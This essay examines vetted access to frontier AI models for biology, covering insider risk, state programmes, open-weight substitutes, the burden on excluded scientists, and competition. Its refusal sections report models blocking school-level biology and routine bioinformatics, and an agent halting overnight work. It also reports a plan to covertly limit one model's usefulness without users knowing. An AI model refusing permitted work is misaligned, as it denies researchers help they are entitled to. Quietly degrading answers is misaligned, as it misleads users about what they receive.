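Feldman and colleagues argue that vouching gives an institution something to lose, not that institutions can detect bad intent. A developer could cut off a university that repeatedly vouched for people who misused the developer's tools, and if developers shared lists of those they had excluded, the university could not simply move to another supplier. Vouching also creates a record linking each use of the model to a named person. Both effects should deter someone who fears being caught, though they would matter less to an attacker who did not expect to survive or who had a government's protection.

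### The insider

In autumn 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to two US senators and several news organisations. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. After a seven-year investigation, the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory, had acted alone in sending the letters.

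Ivins died in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so the case never went to trial. The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) reported that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. The Department of Justice also relied on other evidence, such as Ivins's hours in the laboratory before each mailing.

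If the attribution to Ivins is right, the attacker worked at the kind of institution a developer would be inclined to trust. A court-ordered panel of experts later examined how he passed the checks. According to CBS News' *Panel: Anthrax vetting should have been tougher*, Ivins had a psychiatric history that would have disqualified him from the necessary security clearance. He left it off his medical forms, but on other forms he named a psychiatrist he had seen about a year before the laboratory hired him. The background investigators never interviewed her or read her records.

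The Army also had later chances to reassess Ivins. It granted him a security clearance in September 2004, three years after the letters, and CBS News reports that it did not require periodic reinvestigations until 2009. Reynolds (2011), in *Final Report on Independent Amerithrax Review*, notes that the panel recommended several changes to how the government screens people for work with dangerous agents. The vetting failed partly because the investigators missed things that better ones could have found. But the Army could at least demand medical forms and interview psychiatrists, whereas an AI company that vets an organisation sees much less of each employee and relies on the employer to have vetted them.

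Vetting increases an insider's access. A scientist who could get answers only from a weaker model as a member of the public may face looser safeguards through an employer. Chan and colleagues warn that insiders can get past verification and monitoring, which makes safeguards in the model less effective. Feldman and colleagues concede that no system of access control fully solves this problem.

The added danger may still be smaller than the anthrax case suggests. Ivins already had the spores and the skill to prepare them, and a language model supplies neither. Chan and colleagues expect experts working in their own field to gain speed, breadth and troubleshooting help from AI, but little new basic competence. Insiders from a neighbouring field may gain the most, such as a chemist at a drug company who wants to learn virology. Comparing the chemist's questions with the company's declared purpose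 would have a reasonable chance of exposing this.

The anthrax investigation also supports keeping records. Investigators considered more than 1,000 possible suspects and spent over 600,000 hours on the case. In 2007 genetic tests traced the spores to a single flask. Few people had ever had access to it, so the list of suspects became much shorter. The same information cleared another former Army scientist, publicly known since 2002 to be under investigation, because he had never had access to the rooms that held the flask.

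A developer's records could help in the same way after an attack that involved AI, if they still existed. Anthropic keeps traffic from its strongest models for 30 days, while the anthrax investigators needed about six years to identify the flask. Unless someone had noticed the misuse within a month, the conversations might be gone, and investigators would have only a list of account holders. That list would help, but it would leave many more suspects than a record of what each user had asked.

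### State programmes

A government that wants a biological weapon can set up a real laboratory with trained scientists and a plausible research programme. Feldman and colleagues say their system is not a complete defence against such "front institutions", but they are a little hopeful because banks have learned to detect some criminals who hide behind complicated company structures.

Scientists inside a state programme may also pass vetting while answering honestly. Anthropic gives the example of the Soviet programme Biopreparat, which employed thousands of researchers. Most believed they were doing basic or defensive work because their superiors had not told them the programme's purpose. If a developer had asked those scientists about their intentions, they would have given sincere but misleading answers.

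States may gain less from a restricted model, since they already employ specialists and own advanced laboratories. But Chan and colleagues point out that a modest improvement in a state's capabilities could do more absolute harm than a large improvement in a novice's. A state that failed vetting would also have more alternatives, including running a downloaded model on its own computers or training one itself.

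*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes limits on access to keep dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and other rogue actors, and deterrence between governments to deal with rival powers. Even for terrorists, it lists the validation of customer information among the "wicked" problems, meaning those with no clear technical solution. Vetting may still slow a state down or force it to take risks that an intelligence service could notice, but it would be unwise to rely on a company's vetting to stop a state.

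### What can an excluded person use instead?

Someone who fails vetting can download an open-weight model. One small comparison from September 2026 suggests that the best of these are good enough for some professional biology. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) compared several models' answers to a harmless research question about how a method for removing human DNA from patient samples works. The molecular biologist Joshua Quick wrote the question and graded the answers.

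| Model | Grade | Cost of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, open-weight, at maximum effort | 85% | $0.99 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, open-weight | 85% | $0.05 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75% | $2.15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Refused | About half the cost of DeepSeek's answer |

Opus 5 answers many biology questions in Fable's place, so on this question an unvetted scientist would have done better with Kimi K3, which is free to download. However, the comparison used only one question and one grader, and it did not include Fable or Mythos. Kimi K3 also scored only 75% at a lower effort setting, so the gap between the two models is no larger than the gap between two settings of Kimi K3.

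Marshall and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that closed models lead open ones by about four months. The estimate is for general capability, and the lead in virology or toxin design could be longer or shorter. If it is close to four months, restricting any particular capability delays wider access to it only briefly, and the lasting benefit comes from always restricting the newest capabilities.

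The gap can also close through copying, according to Anthropic. Since February 2026 it has disrupted further attempts by seven Chinese AI labs to train models on Claude's answers without permission, which it calls illicit distillation. In Anthropic's own research, a model trained this way could gain dangerous abilities in biology even when the copied conversations contained little biology, and Claude's safeguards did not carry over. Anthropic had seen no such attempts on the Mythos models it reserves for approved customers. Restricting access may therefore slow the spread of a model's abilities as well as misuse of the model itself, though copiers can still target Fable, which is the same underlying model with tighter safeguards.

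Open-weight models also have weaker safeguards than the strictest closed ones. The best open-weight model that Marshall and colleagues tested refused fewer than half of the restricted questions. *ABC-Bench* (2026) stresses that a developer cannot recall an open model after releasing it, and recommends tiered access for some of the skills it tested, such as designing DNA fragments and running laboratory robots. It proposes suppressing, for all users, models' ability to get past DNA suppliers' safety checks.

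Specialised biological tools are even more widely available. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. The researchers examined 57 of the most advanced in detail. Of those they considered potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open-source. Across the tools, they found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how hard it was to obtain.

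Some developers of these tools try to make them safer by leaving data about dangerous viruses out of the training. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, report that this filtering noticeably lowered the performance of two leading models, ESM3 and Evo 2, on tasks involving viruses. But further training on viral data restored some of Evo 2's ability, and Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* warns that harmful knowledge may survive in a filtered model. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want to extend tiered access to the data. They would leave the vast majority of biological data open and let only approved researchers work with the part that could teach a model to make viruses more dangerous.

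A design tool can only partly replace Mythos, because it can propose a protein but does not read the literature, plan an experiment or explain why the last one failed. The tools also have limits. Researchers have used Evo models to design complete viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of them worked in the laboratory. But Chan and colleagues know of no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen that researchers then made and tested. An attacker might combine an open design tool with an open-weight general model, so the value of restricting Mythos depends on how much worse that combination is than Mythos.

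### How much risk might tiered access remove?

How much misuse tiered access prevents depends on whether the people it excludes have substitutes, as a rough calculation illustrates. Suppose people who cannot pass vetting make 80% of the attempts to misuse a frontier model for a biological weapon, 60% of those people have no equally good alternative, and the safeguards stop 90% of the attempts by this last group. Tiered access then prevents 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9, or about 43%, of all the attempts. These numbers are invented, and the table shows how the result changes when they do.

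| Scenario | Cannot pass vetting | No equal alternative | Stopped by the safeguards | Attempts prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 43% |
| Good substitutes | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 14% |
| Good substitutes, near-perfect safeguards | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.99 | 16% |
| Block with no exceptions | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 54% |
| Block with no exceptions, good substitutes | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 18% |

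If open-weight models improve until only 20% of the excluded people lack an equal alternative, the share of attempts prevented falls by two thirds. Making the safeguards almost perfect then recovers less than two percentage points. The availability of equal alternatives matters most here, and a developer has little control over it because other companies decide what to release.

With few substitutes, the exceptions for vetted users reduce protection by about 11 percentage points, from 54% to 43%. With good substitutes, they reduce it by about four. As free substitutes improve, the restriction protects less, but admitting more people also becomes less risky. A developer that kept its vetting just as strict while open-weight models caught up would burden scientists just as much for a shrinking benefit.

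The calculation gives every attempt equal weight, which probably overstates the benefit of vetting. If people who can pass, such as insiders and state scientists, are on average four times as dangerous per attempt as those who cannot, then those who cannot pass account for only half of the danger (0.8 out of 1.6). Under the starting assumptions, vetting would then prevent 27% of the danger instead of 43%.

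However, the example leaves out the benefit of pushing an attacker towards a slightly worse tool, which might still cause a difficult project to fail. The 90% also has to be a share of whole attempts rather than single requests. Nobody outside the companies can estimate these shares with much confidence, and the companies may not be able to either.

### Are large or wealthy organisations safer?

Drug companies with thousands of employees can pass vetting more easily than small ones, so it matters whether they are less likely to misuse a model. In the anthrax case, the Army's laboratory was large, well funded and under government oversight, but ProPublica's *Secret reports with security spotty many had access to anthrax* described patchy security there. The case shows that size and official status do not guarantee safety, though one case is not enough to conclude that large institutions are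 more dangerous.

A large company can separate duties more easily than a small one, but it also has more people who might misuse their access. If one approved user in a million did so each year, a company with 10,000 approved users would face about a 1% chance of misuse per year, and a start-up with ten users would face a 0.001% chance. But a thousand such start-ups would together carry the same risk as the large company, and a developer would find it harder to supervise a thousand customers than one.

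On this reasoning, the number of people with access should matter, and so should how closely someone watches what they do. Feldman and colleagues suggest four signs of trustworthiness: a biosafety committee, publicly funded research under established oversight, a good compliance record and an existing relationship with the developer. They would set a higher standard for more dangerous models. Revenue and headcount are not on their list, but a company that already spends heavily on AI can more easily meet the last criterion. That criterion is also the weakest evidence of safety, because a customer can buy office software from a developer for years without showing how it would handle a dangerous experiment.

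## Who is left out, and what does it cost them?

Some scientists have no institution that will apply for access on their behalf. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a virologist in Taiwan wrote that their university had no institutional account and no budget for one, so researchers there paid for subscriptions themselves. OpenAI's safeguards blocked the virologist's questions, and its trusted access programmes do not accept individuals. The university could apply as a new customer, but someone in its administration would have to take on the paperwork and the legal risk.

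A rule excludes this virologist. Other scientists could qualify, but only at a cost they can hardly afford or after a wait their competitors did not face. For example, OpenAI's *Request access* lists "enterprise-grade security systems" among the conditions for access to GPT-Rosalind, and a start-up may have to build these from scratch.

| Group | Published or reported term | Kind of barrier |
|---|---|---|
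| Researchers applying alone | OpenAI admits only organisations; Anthropic's reported terms exclude individual plans | Rule |
| Small biotechnology firms | OpenAI requires insider-risk controls, a named person to run them and, for GPT-Rosalind, enterprise-grade security | Cost |
| Academic laboratories | OpenAI requires a signatory who can bind the institution; its special access programme also requires a service agreement | Delay, or a rule where the university has no agreement |
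| Users of third-party clouds | Anthropic's reported terms exclude these platforms, and its August classifier update reached them late | Rule for vetted access, delay for the update |
| Scientists outside the United States | OpenAI kept GPT-Rosalind to US customers until 11 September; Anthropic does not offer Claude in some countries | Delay (now over), or a rule |

Academic laboratories face a delay because a professor normally lacks the authority to sign for a university. OpenAI requires whoever submits the biology form to have that authority and "all internal approvals". The form also commits the institution to cover certain legal claims, so a university's lawyers will probably want to read it first.

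Anthropic stores Mythos traffic for 30 days by default, which may also exclude some organisations that cannot let their data be stored. Until its alternative arrangement is ready, Anthropic lets eligible cybersecurity customers who already had a no-storage agreement keep that agreement for Mythos 5.2, but it mentions no such exception for life scientists. A hospital laboratory with strict rules about patient data might therefore pass vetting and still be unable to use the model.

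### What scientists have reported

The best-known complaints date from the launch of Fable 5 in June 2026. The Verge tested it with school-level biology questions, according to AIChief's *Claude Fable Dodges the Powerhouse of the Cell*. Fable did not explain cell membranes, mitochondria, mRNA vaccines or the causes of hay fever, though it did answer "what is cancer" and "what is DNA". The diverted questions went to Opus 4.8, which usually answered correctly. Anthropic told The Verge that it had deliberately made the safeguards "overly conservative". *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026) reported similar customer complaints about other harmless prompts.

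These blocks were embarrassing but did little harm, since an older model can explain mitochondria well, and Anthropic's August update dealt with many questions of this kind. Blocks on professional work do more harm. In July, a user wrote in *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?* that since the release of GPT-5.6, OpenAI's tools had often refused even to debug code or summarise results in computational biology.

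In the other forum thread, an academic reported that Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, stopped with a warning about biological research while running overnight before a deadline. The academic worried about scientists in Brazil and other countries where computing, software and laboratory supplies are already harder to get. A doctoral student in the United States, who had worked in immunology for five years, said the restrictions affected half their work. Another post describes a blocked question about whether the acidity inside a cell changes while a virus replicates there.

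The posts are anonymous and unverified, and scientists who have no trouble getting access rarely post about it. They are good evidence that the published terms shut out real researchers, but not of how many. Some users may also give up needlessly. The July poster believed that trusted access was available only in the United States, or at least hard for individuals to get. OpenAI's biology terms do not limit access to the United States, although GPT-Rosalind was still restricted to US customers at the time.

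Geographic exclusion is better documented in cybersecurity than in biology. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small group of mainly US companies to fix weaknesses in their software. In May, Schaefer (2026) reported in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* that the European Commission had tried for weeks to get access and had met the company four or five times. Leading US banks already had the model, while European banks could not test their defences against it. Stéphanie Yon-Courtin, a French member of the European Parliament, demanded access "on equal terms".

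The exclusion was only partly Anthropic's choice, because the White House opposed wider access on security grounds. Meanwhile, OpenAI was sharing its own cybersecurity model with EU authorities, and Anthropic later extended its programme to more than fifteen countries. Banks are exposed to attack while they wait for such a tool, whereas laboratories waiting for a biology model lose research time, which is harder for outsiders to see.

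### Has anyone measured the loss?

No published study measures how much research time or output scientists have lost to these restrictions, and the available figures only count refusals. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), the paper on the benchmark LatchBio described, concludes that refusing routine tasks has "a real cost to legitimate research", but it does not estimate the loss in hours, money or delayed results.

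The harm from a refusal is hard to estimate because it depends on whether the scientist can use another model instead. *RefusalBench* (Weidener and Brkić, 2026) gave 19 models the same biology prompts and found refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. A scientist who is free to switch may lose ten minutes, but one whose university has approved only one supplier, or whose overnight job stops at two in the morning, loses much more. Some of this harm may also bring no gain in safety. Claude Opus 4.7 was much worse than earlier versions at separating risky prompts from harmless ones, and no better at detecting dual-use ones.

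The closest thing to a measured loss is the 0.7-point gap between Mythos and Fable on general scientific tasks. That gap is an average, so the loss in virology could still be large.

Developers know when each organisation applied and when it got access, so they could find out more by comparing similar laboratories that they admitted early and late. If they had more qualified applicants than they could process at once, they could admit them in random order, which would make the comparison much more reliable.

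### Why the same requirements weigh more on small firms

Suppose a firm spends $150,000 in the first year on security, biosafety oversight and legal review to meet a developer's conditions. The figure is invented, but it is roughly what a company might pay to employ one more scientist. The last column of the table shows how much the model would have to improve the firm's research to cover this cost if the firm must spend the money before applying and has a 50% chance of rejection.

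| Annual research budget | Cost as a share of the budget | Improvement needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| $3 million | 5% | 10% |
| $50 million | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| $10 billion | 0.0015% | 0.003% |

Almost any improvement justifies an application for the largest company, but the smallest needs a 10% gain in research productivity and must decide whether to apply before its scientists have tried the model. A careful manager might reasonably decide not to apply, and the firm would then not be counted among rejected applicants.

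The real difference could be larger, because a big drug company's existing controls may bring its extra cost close to zero. It could also be smaller, because the big company has many more users to supervise, and a small firm may need some of the same controls anyway to satisfy investors or regulators. The small firm's $150,000 also reduces risk less, because fewer people there could misuse the model.

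### Free seats and research credits

Both companies give scientists free or cheap access to their general models. Under Anthropic's August offer, a standard seat is free for a year, and a premium seat with five times the usage costs $15 a month. A laboratory with five premium seats would pay $900 a year. Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists* sets a minimum of one seat, so a scientist working alone at a small non-profit institute can qualify.

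Anthropic also gives research credits, now up to $50,000 per project. In *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026), the company says it has supported hundreds of projects and names 20 partner foundations, institutions and research groups. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches "AI for Science" grant program* reported that the programme excluded applicants from countries including China, Russia and Iran.

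OpenAI's offer is larger but has stricter entry conditions. *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* promises free access for 100,000 researchers through 2027, starting with 10,000, and argues that a handful of companies and wealthy laboratories should not get most of frontier AI's benefits. Yet OpenAI accepts only selected degree-granting universities with a high level of research activity, which tend to be better resourced. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, applicants must also have published relevant research in the past three years. A new doctoral student would have to join as one of the four collaborators that an approved researcher may invite.

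None of these offers includes access to restricted biology capabilities. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* still advises against using Fable, including version 5.2, for professional biology or drug development. A biologist who spent research credits on Fable could lose some of them to refusals, because Anthropic charges for blocked biology requests. OpenAI launched its academic programme with the GPT-5.6 models, the family that the forum user blamed in July for the new blocks.

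Passing Anthropic's biosecurity review for research credits does not count towards the vetting for looser safeguards. The company assesses every credit application to make sure the project would not speed up harmful work. But under the programme's guidance, successful applicants get no access to non-public models and no exemption from the usage policy. Anthropic can therefore judge a vaccine project safe enough to fund and still block the scientist's questions about it. The assessment may be too light to justify looser safeguards, but it would at least be a start on vetting scientists for them.

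Small biotechnology companies benefit least from these arrangements. They do not qualify for either company's free academic seats, and a cheaper subscription would not save them enough to hire an insider-threat lead or buy a security system.

### When is unequal treatment fair?

If the virologist in Taiwan is who they say they are, OpenAI is withholding help from a harmless person because it cannot tell them apart from a dangerous one. Even if this is legal, it is reasonable to ask whether it is fair.

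Quarantine raises the same question. If a passenger on a ship has a deadly infection, the authorities may confine everyone on board, including many people who turn out to be healthy. Most of us accept this when the disease is severe and no quick test exists. We would object if the authorities had a test but offered it only to first-class passengers.

A block on virology for all unverified users is defensible on the same grounds. But developers now have a rough way to verify users, and a scientist whose employer will not apply cannot use it. OpenAI already checks the government ID of the person who submits an application for GPT-Rosalind, so it could also check the identity of a researcher who applies alone.

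An institution can do more than confirm a scientist's identity, though. It can also supervise the laboratory and discipline its staff. A developer can therefore fairly ask an independent scientist for a substitute for that oversight, such as a named supervisor or approval from a local biosafety committee. Terms that have little to do with risk are harder to defend. Signing a service agreement with OpenAI does not make a university's virologists safer. Buying Claude through Amazon does not make a laboratory more dangerous either, although Anthropic may have a good technical reason for that rule if it can monitor use less closely on another company's servers.

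Past conduct is a better criterion, but it favours those who already have access. Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, told Schaefer that Anthropic's approach to Mythos might be an attempt to limit leaks and bureaucracy while getting the best outside testers. Law said the UK's AI Security Institute had a proven record, while the EU's AI Office was an "unknown quantity". Choosing the first few testers this way is sensible, but as a permanent rule it would be circular, because the AI Office cannot build a record of handling such models until it has access to one.

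Vetting individuals would help, but it would create new inequalities. The doctoral student in the forum thread proposed a yearly check of each scientist's background, qualifications and publications, and apologised to colleagues abroad because the background check would be easiest for US citizens. Vetting one scientist may cost much more than vetting another who is equally harmless. Fairness requires a developer to make some effort to vet scientists whose records are inconvenient to check, rather than turn them all away, though it needn't spend without limit.

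Scientists compete for grants and to publish first, so a tool that speeds up one group's work can leave another group worse off than if nobody had it. This can happen even though a developer owes nobody its best model and a scientist without Mythos can still do everything they could do before it existed.

Everyone benefits if vetting prevents an attack, but independent scientists and small firms bear an outsized share of the burden. Authorities that quarantine people usually feed them and sometimes replace their lost wages. The nearest equivalent here would be for developers or governments to pay for vetting applicants who cannot afford it.

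## How could restricted access harm competition?

Restricted access harms competition when it leaves patients and health systems with fewer new medicines, longer waits for them or higher prices. A small biotechnology firm that fails vetting may lose months of research, but if other firms develop the same medicine just as quickly and sell it as cheaply, only the rejected firm and its investors are worse off.

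Developers sell AI models for biology, and drug companies that use those models compete to discover medicines. A developer can do much damage to competition in drug discovery only if it has market power in selling models, which means that its customers cannot easily replace what it sells.

### Does any developer have market power?

Economists define a market by asking whether a single company that controlled a group of products could profitably raise their prices by 5% or 10%. If the increase would lose money because too many customers would leave, the group is too narrow, and the economists add the products those customers would buy instead.

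In drug research, how easily a user can switch AI providers depends on the task. A company that uses Claude to check manufacturing records could move to almost any strong general model. A company that wants new molecules could go to a specialist such as Chai Discovery. Gibney's *After ‘dropping a bomb’ in AI drug development space* (2026) reports that Chai signed deals in 2026 with Eli Lilly, GSK, Bristol Myers Squibb, Novartis, Pfizer, Roche and Gilead. But a virologist who wants one model to read the literature, plan an experiment and work out why the previous experiment failed has fewer options, because most other models are weaker and the public versions of the strongest ones block many of the virologist's questions.

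The market for general AI models has few big sellers. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic took 40% of business spending on these models at the end of 2025, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Those shares cover every use, including a lot of programming, so they are a poor guide to market shares in biology. They also change fast. OpenAI had about half the market two years earlier, according to Ramzanali and Rajan's *AI Neutrality* (2026).

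Large drug companies tend to use several AI suppliers. Novo Nordisk, for example, works with both Anthropic and OpenAI (Mills, *OpenAI has acquired Orchestra Bio*, 2026). 虎嗅网's *AI公司竞相布局生命科学* (2026) argues that such companies can combine tools from different developers. On this view, drug research is short of companies' own experimental data, especially their unpublished failures, and of the laboratories and clinical organisation to test ideas, rather than of good models. A company with all of these can bargain with a model seller.

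A company that buys from two suppliers may still be unable to replace one with the other. Bristol Myers Squibb, for example, might use Chai to design molecules and Claude to plan trials. Losing Claude would then harm its trial planning, however well Chai designed molecules.

Small firms are in a weaker position, for a reason that market shares do not capture. OpenAI and Anthropic vet applicants on similar criteria, so a start-up that cannot afford the controls for one will often fail with the other as well. Competition between the two companies therefore does little to help that start-up. Its real alternatives are public and open-weight models, and if open-weight models are only about four months behind in biology, the developers' power over it lasts about four months at a time. Ramzanali and Rajan call this kind of market a "serial monopoly", in which successive leaders each hold a short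 monopoly. They think it can do lasting damage because small early advantages compound.

No developer seems to have lasting power over AI for biology as a whole. A developer more plausibly has temporary power over particular customers who need the restricted capabilities.

### A head start for early partners

Suppose two companies are looking for an antibody against the same target. One gets access to a restricted model in April and the other in September. The first company tests more designs over the summer, finds a good one and files for a patent. The second company, or its investors, may then have to choose between designing around the patent and dropping the project.

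A five-month head start is only about 3–4% of the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a new drug, but a few weeks can decide a patent race. If the only effect is that the company with early access gets its drug to patients five months sooner, the head start has done some good. It does harm if the other company gives up, because patients then have one medicine where they might have had two, and its seller can charge more.

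Other advantages can outweigh an early start. As 虎嗅网 points out, AI can shorten the search for a molecule but does not remove the need for animal tests, clinical trials or approval, so a company that runs trials well may overtake one that found its molecule first. Ellis-Taitt (2026) observes in *AI Labs Are No Longer Just Selling Tools To Drug Developers* that the early gains reported by Anthropic's partners do not require trial results, so big drug companies can act on them first. However, the gains from faster paperwork do not depend on vetted access.

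A single staggered launch is not much of a concern, because a developer has to start with some users and a small first group is easier to supervise. However, OpenAI has again limited its newest biology model to a small set of approved organisations. Repeated staggered launches would harm competition if the same companies got access first every time, because their successive five-month leads would amount to a permanent lead.

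### Higher costs for small rivals

Economists use the phrase "raising rivals' costs" for conduct that makes competitors less efficient without excluding them outright. Vetting can have this effect because much of its cost is fixed, which burdens small firms most.

Fixed costs mainly affect how many firms take part. If fewer small biotechnology companies can use the best tools, the industry has fewer independent drug candidates. Large drug companies might gain from weaker competition, although they would also have fewer candidates to buy. The AI developer would lose customers, and it would gain nothing unless it had drug interests of its own, so this harm could arise without anyone intending it.

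Specialist AI companies face a different problem, because they may want to build on a frontier model while competing with its developer. Ellis-Taitt thinks the smaller ones have little time to show that they offer something the big developers cannot build or buy. OpenAI's rule against putting GPT-Rosalind into products for outside customers makes this harder.

Some investors are more hopeful and think AI companies' interest in drugs could bring independent biotechnology firms new buyers, investors and customers, as Davis (2026) reports in *Big Tech's AI ambitions could be a boon for biotech startups*. Anthropic's purchase of Mithril Medicine is an example. Such purchases are good news for founders who want to sell, but less so for those who need access to the model to stay independent.

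### Favouring the developer's own drugs

A developer that also discovers drugs could deny or delay a competing drug company's access, or keep more of its questions blocked. It could also give its own scientists a newer model. Outsiders would have trouble distinguishing any of this from ordinary caution.

The launch of Fable 5 showed that a developer can weaken a model on one narrow subject without the user knowing. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* quotes the system card, in which Anthropic said it would limit Fable's usefulness for building frontier language models in a way that would not be visible to users. Anthropic expected the measure to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After criticism, Anthropic switched to a visible fallback. The biology safeguards were visible from the start, and nothing suggests that Anthropic has secretly weakened a model for a drug company.

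Anthropic currently has little reason to restrict access to hold back competing drug developers, because its own drug work is aimed at overlooked diseases, as WTOP News reported in *AI giant Anthropic creates drug research tool* (2026).

By buying a whole pharmaceutical company, a frontier developer could suddenly own medicines that compete with those of many of its customers. Ellis-Taitt reports that Edward Kliphuis, of the investment firm Sofinnova, expects such a purchase in 2027.

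### Learning from customers' research

Conversations that a developer stores for safety monitoring can include a customer's unpublished drug research. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic could keep material for up to two years if its classifiers had flagged it, according to the newsletter *AI's Landlord Era*, which cites CyberNews. Anthropic would therefore probably have kept records of a drug project close to the restricted subjects for much longer than the usual 30 days.

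Ramzanali and Rajan list copying from customer data among the abuses that have occurred in neighbouring technology markets and could spread to AI. Ben Thompson of Stratechery noted that Anthropic had promised not to train on the stored data but had not handed it to a third party, and he predicted that the company would eventually use it. His prediction is a guess, and Anthropic's next change to the policy went in the opposite direction.

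Customers can lose out even if nobody at the developer ever looks at their records. A company that fears the developer will copy its work will hold back its best data and get worse advice from the model as a result. The developer's own drug team can show the model everything without that fear. A credible information barrier between the safety staff and the drug team would therefore help the developer's sales as well as its customers.

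### When would refusing a customer pay?

Economists assess suspected foreclosure by asking whether the seller could hurt a rival by withholding its product (ability), whether it would gain more than it lost by doing so (incentive), and whether competition in the rival's market would suffer (effect).

Suppose ten small firms together pay a developer $2 million a year for access to its model. The developer is also working on drugs, and weakening these ten competitors would be worth $5 million a year to it. If the firms have no alternative, the developer has an incentive to refuse them access, because it would lose $2 million in revenue and gain $5 million. But if 80% of their work moves to an equally good rival model, refusal does only a fifth of the harm, and the developer's gain falls to $1 million, which is less than the revenue it would lose.

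| Share of the firms' work that moves to an equal model | Gain from weakening them | Revenue lost | Net result for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $5 million | $2 million | +$3 million |
| 40% | $3 million | $2 million | +$1 million |
| 60% | $2 million | $2 million | 0 |
| 80% | $1 million | $2 million | −$1 million |

Refusal stops being profitable once 60% of the work moves elsewhere. This break-even point depends on how profitable the customers were. If the developer spent half of the $2 million in revenue on computing to serve them, refusing would lose it only $1 million in profit, and the break-even point would rise to 80%.

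A developer can have a stronger incentive to delay access than to refuse it. Admitting the ten firms three months late would cost the developer $500,000 in revenue, but if a patent race ended in those months, the developer might still collect much of the $5 million.

The $5 million is the least certain number in the example. A developer that works only on diseases nobody else is pursuing gains nothing by weakening other drug firms. Even a developer with a strong model and competing drugs could instead profit by charging those firms more.

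Medicines compete with others for the same disease, so refusing access to ten firms could harm competition even though they are a tiny part of the drug industry. If the ten included three of the four firms working on a rare disease, the refusals could remove most of the competition to treat it.

The calculation cannot reveal a motive. A developer might turn away the ten firms for good safety reasons and profit from it anyway.

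### The Windsurf case

The best-documented case of a developer cutting off a customer comes from programming. Windsurf sold a coding assistant that relied heavily on Claude, and by April 2025 it had annualised revenue of $100 million. In early May the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for $3 billion. Ramzanali and Rajan write that less than a month later, Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice that it would lose access to the Claude 3 Sonnet models.

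An Anthropic spokesperson said the company was prioritising capacity for "sustainable partnerships". Two days after the notice, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, also mentioned working with long-term customers, but said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Anthropic had a further interest because it was building up its own coding assistant, Claude Code.

Anthropic could hurt Windsurf, and some frustrated users left for competitors, but the lasting effect is harder to establish. OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf fell through, partly over how OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft would affect Windsurf. Google then hired Windsurf's chief executive and other leaders in a $2.4 billion deal, and Cognition, another coding company, bought the rest. By November 2025, Windsurf's users could choose from more than 20 models, including Claude.

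Brookings describes two later cases. Anthropic cut off OpenAI in August 2025, saying that OpenAI had used Claude to test GPT-5 before its launch. In January 2026, Anthropic blocked xAI, which had been reaching Claude through the coding tool Cursor.

In all three cases, Anthropic acted against a rival maker of AI models or a company about to join one. A vaccine company is not in that position, but a start-up that sells drug-research software built on Claude might be if OpenAI, which bought Orchestra Bio in October 2026, offered to buy it.

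The Windsurf case is also a reason to question a developer's first explanation. Capacity may have been a real constraint, but it was not the only reason. A developer that cites safety when it rejects a biotechnology firm could likewise be leaving out other reasons, although no public case shows that this has happened.

### What the critics were criticising

The Brookings article argues that a company has an inherent conflict of interest when it sells customers an input they need and also uses that input to compete with them. It quotes Anthropic's commercial terms, which forbid customers to use its services to "build a competing product or service" without approval. Read literally, the clause might cover a medicine that competed with one of Anthropic's own, though there is no sign that Anthropic reads it that way. The article's examples come from coding, legal and financial software, not drug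 research. It also concedes that cutting off a customer may fail, because the customer can switch to another developer or to a cheap Chinese open-weight model.

In June 2026, Thompson and the policy writer Dean Ball complained about restrictions on Fable 5 other than the block on virology. Thompson objected to the 30-day storage rule and to the limits on building rival language models. Reece (2026) quotes Thompson describing a "hard-nosed but understandable business decision to cut off would-be competitors", which fits the limits on rival models much better than the block on virology. But Thompson also predicted, more broadly, that Anthropic would restrict outside companies' access to its models in the name of safety while selling more directly to end users.

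Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* called the visible biology and cybersecurity filters frustrating but consistent with Anthropic's principles, and directed its main criticism at the hidden limits on AI development. These critics give reasons to watch how a developer uses safety arguments, but no evidence that the biology safeguards were meant to exclude competitors.

### Rivalry and the case for waiting

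Anthropic dropped the storage rule for Fable in September 2026 while it prepared a replacement. In that week's Stratechery newsletter, Thompson and Sharp attributed the change to the company's need for revenue and strong competition from OpenAI. But storage remained the default for Mythos, the model that vetted biologists use. Competition seems to have helped most business customers before it helped the few who depend on trusted access.

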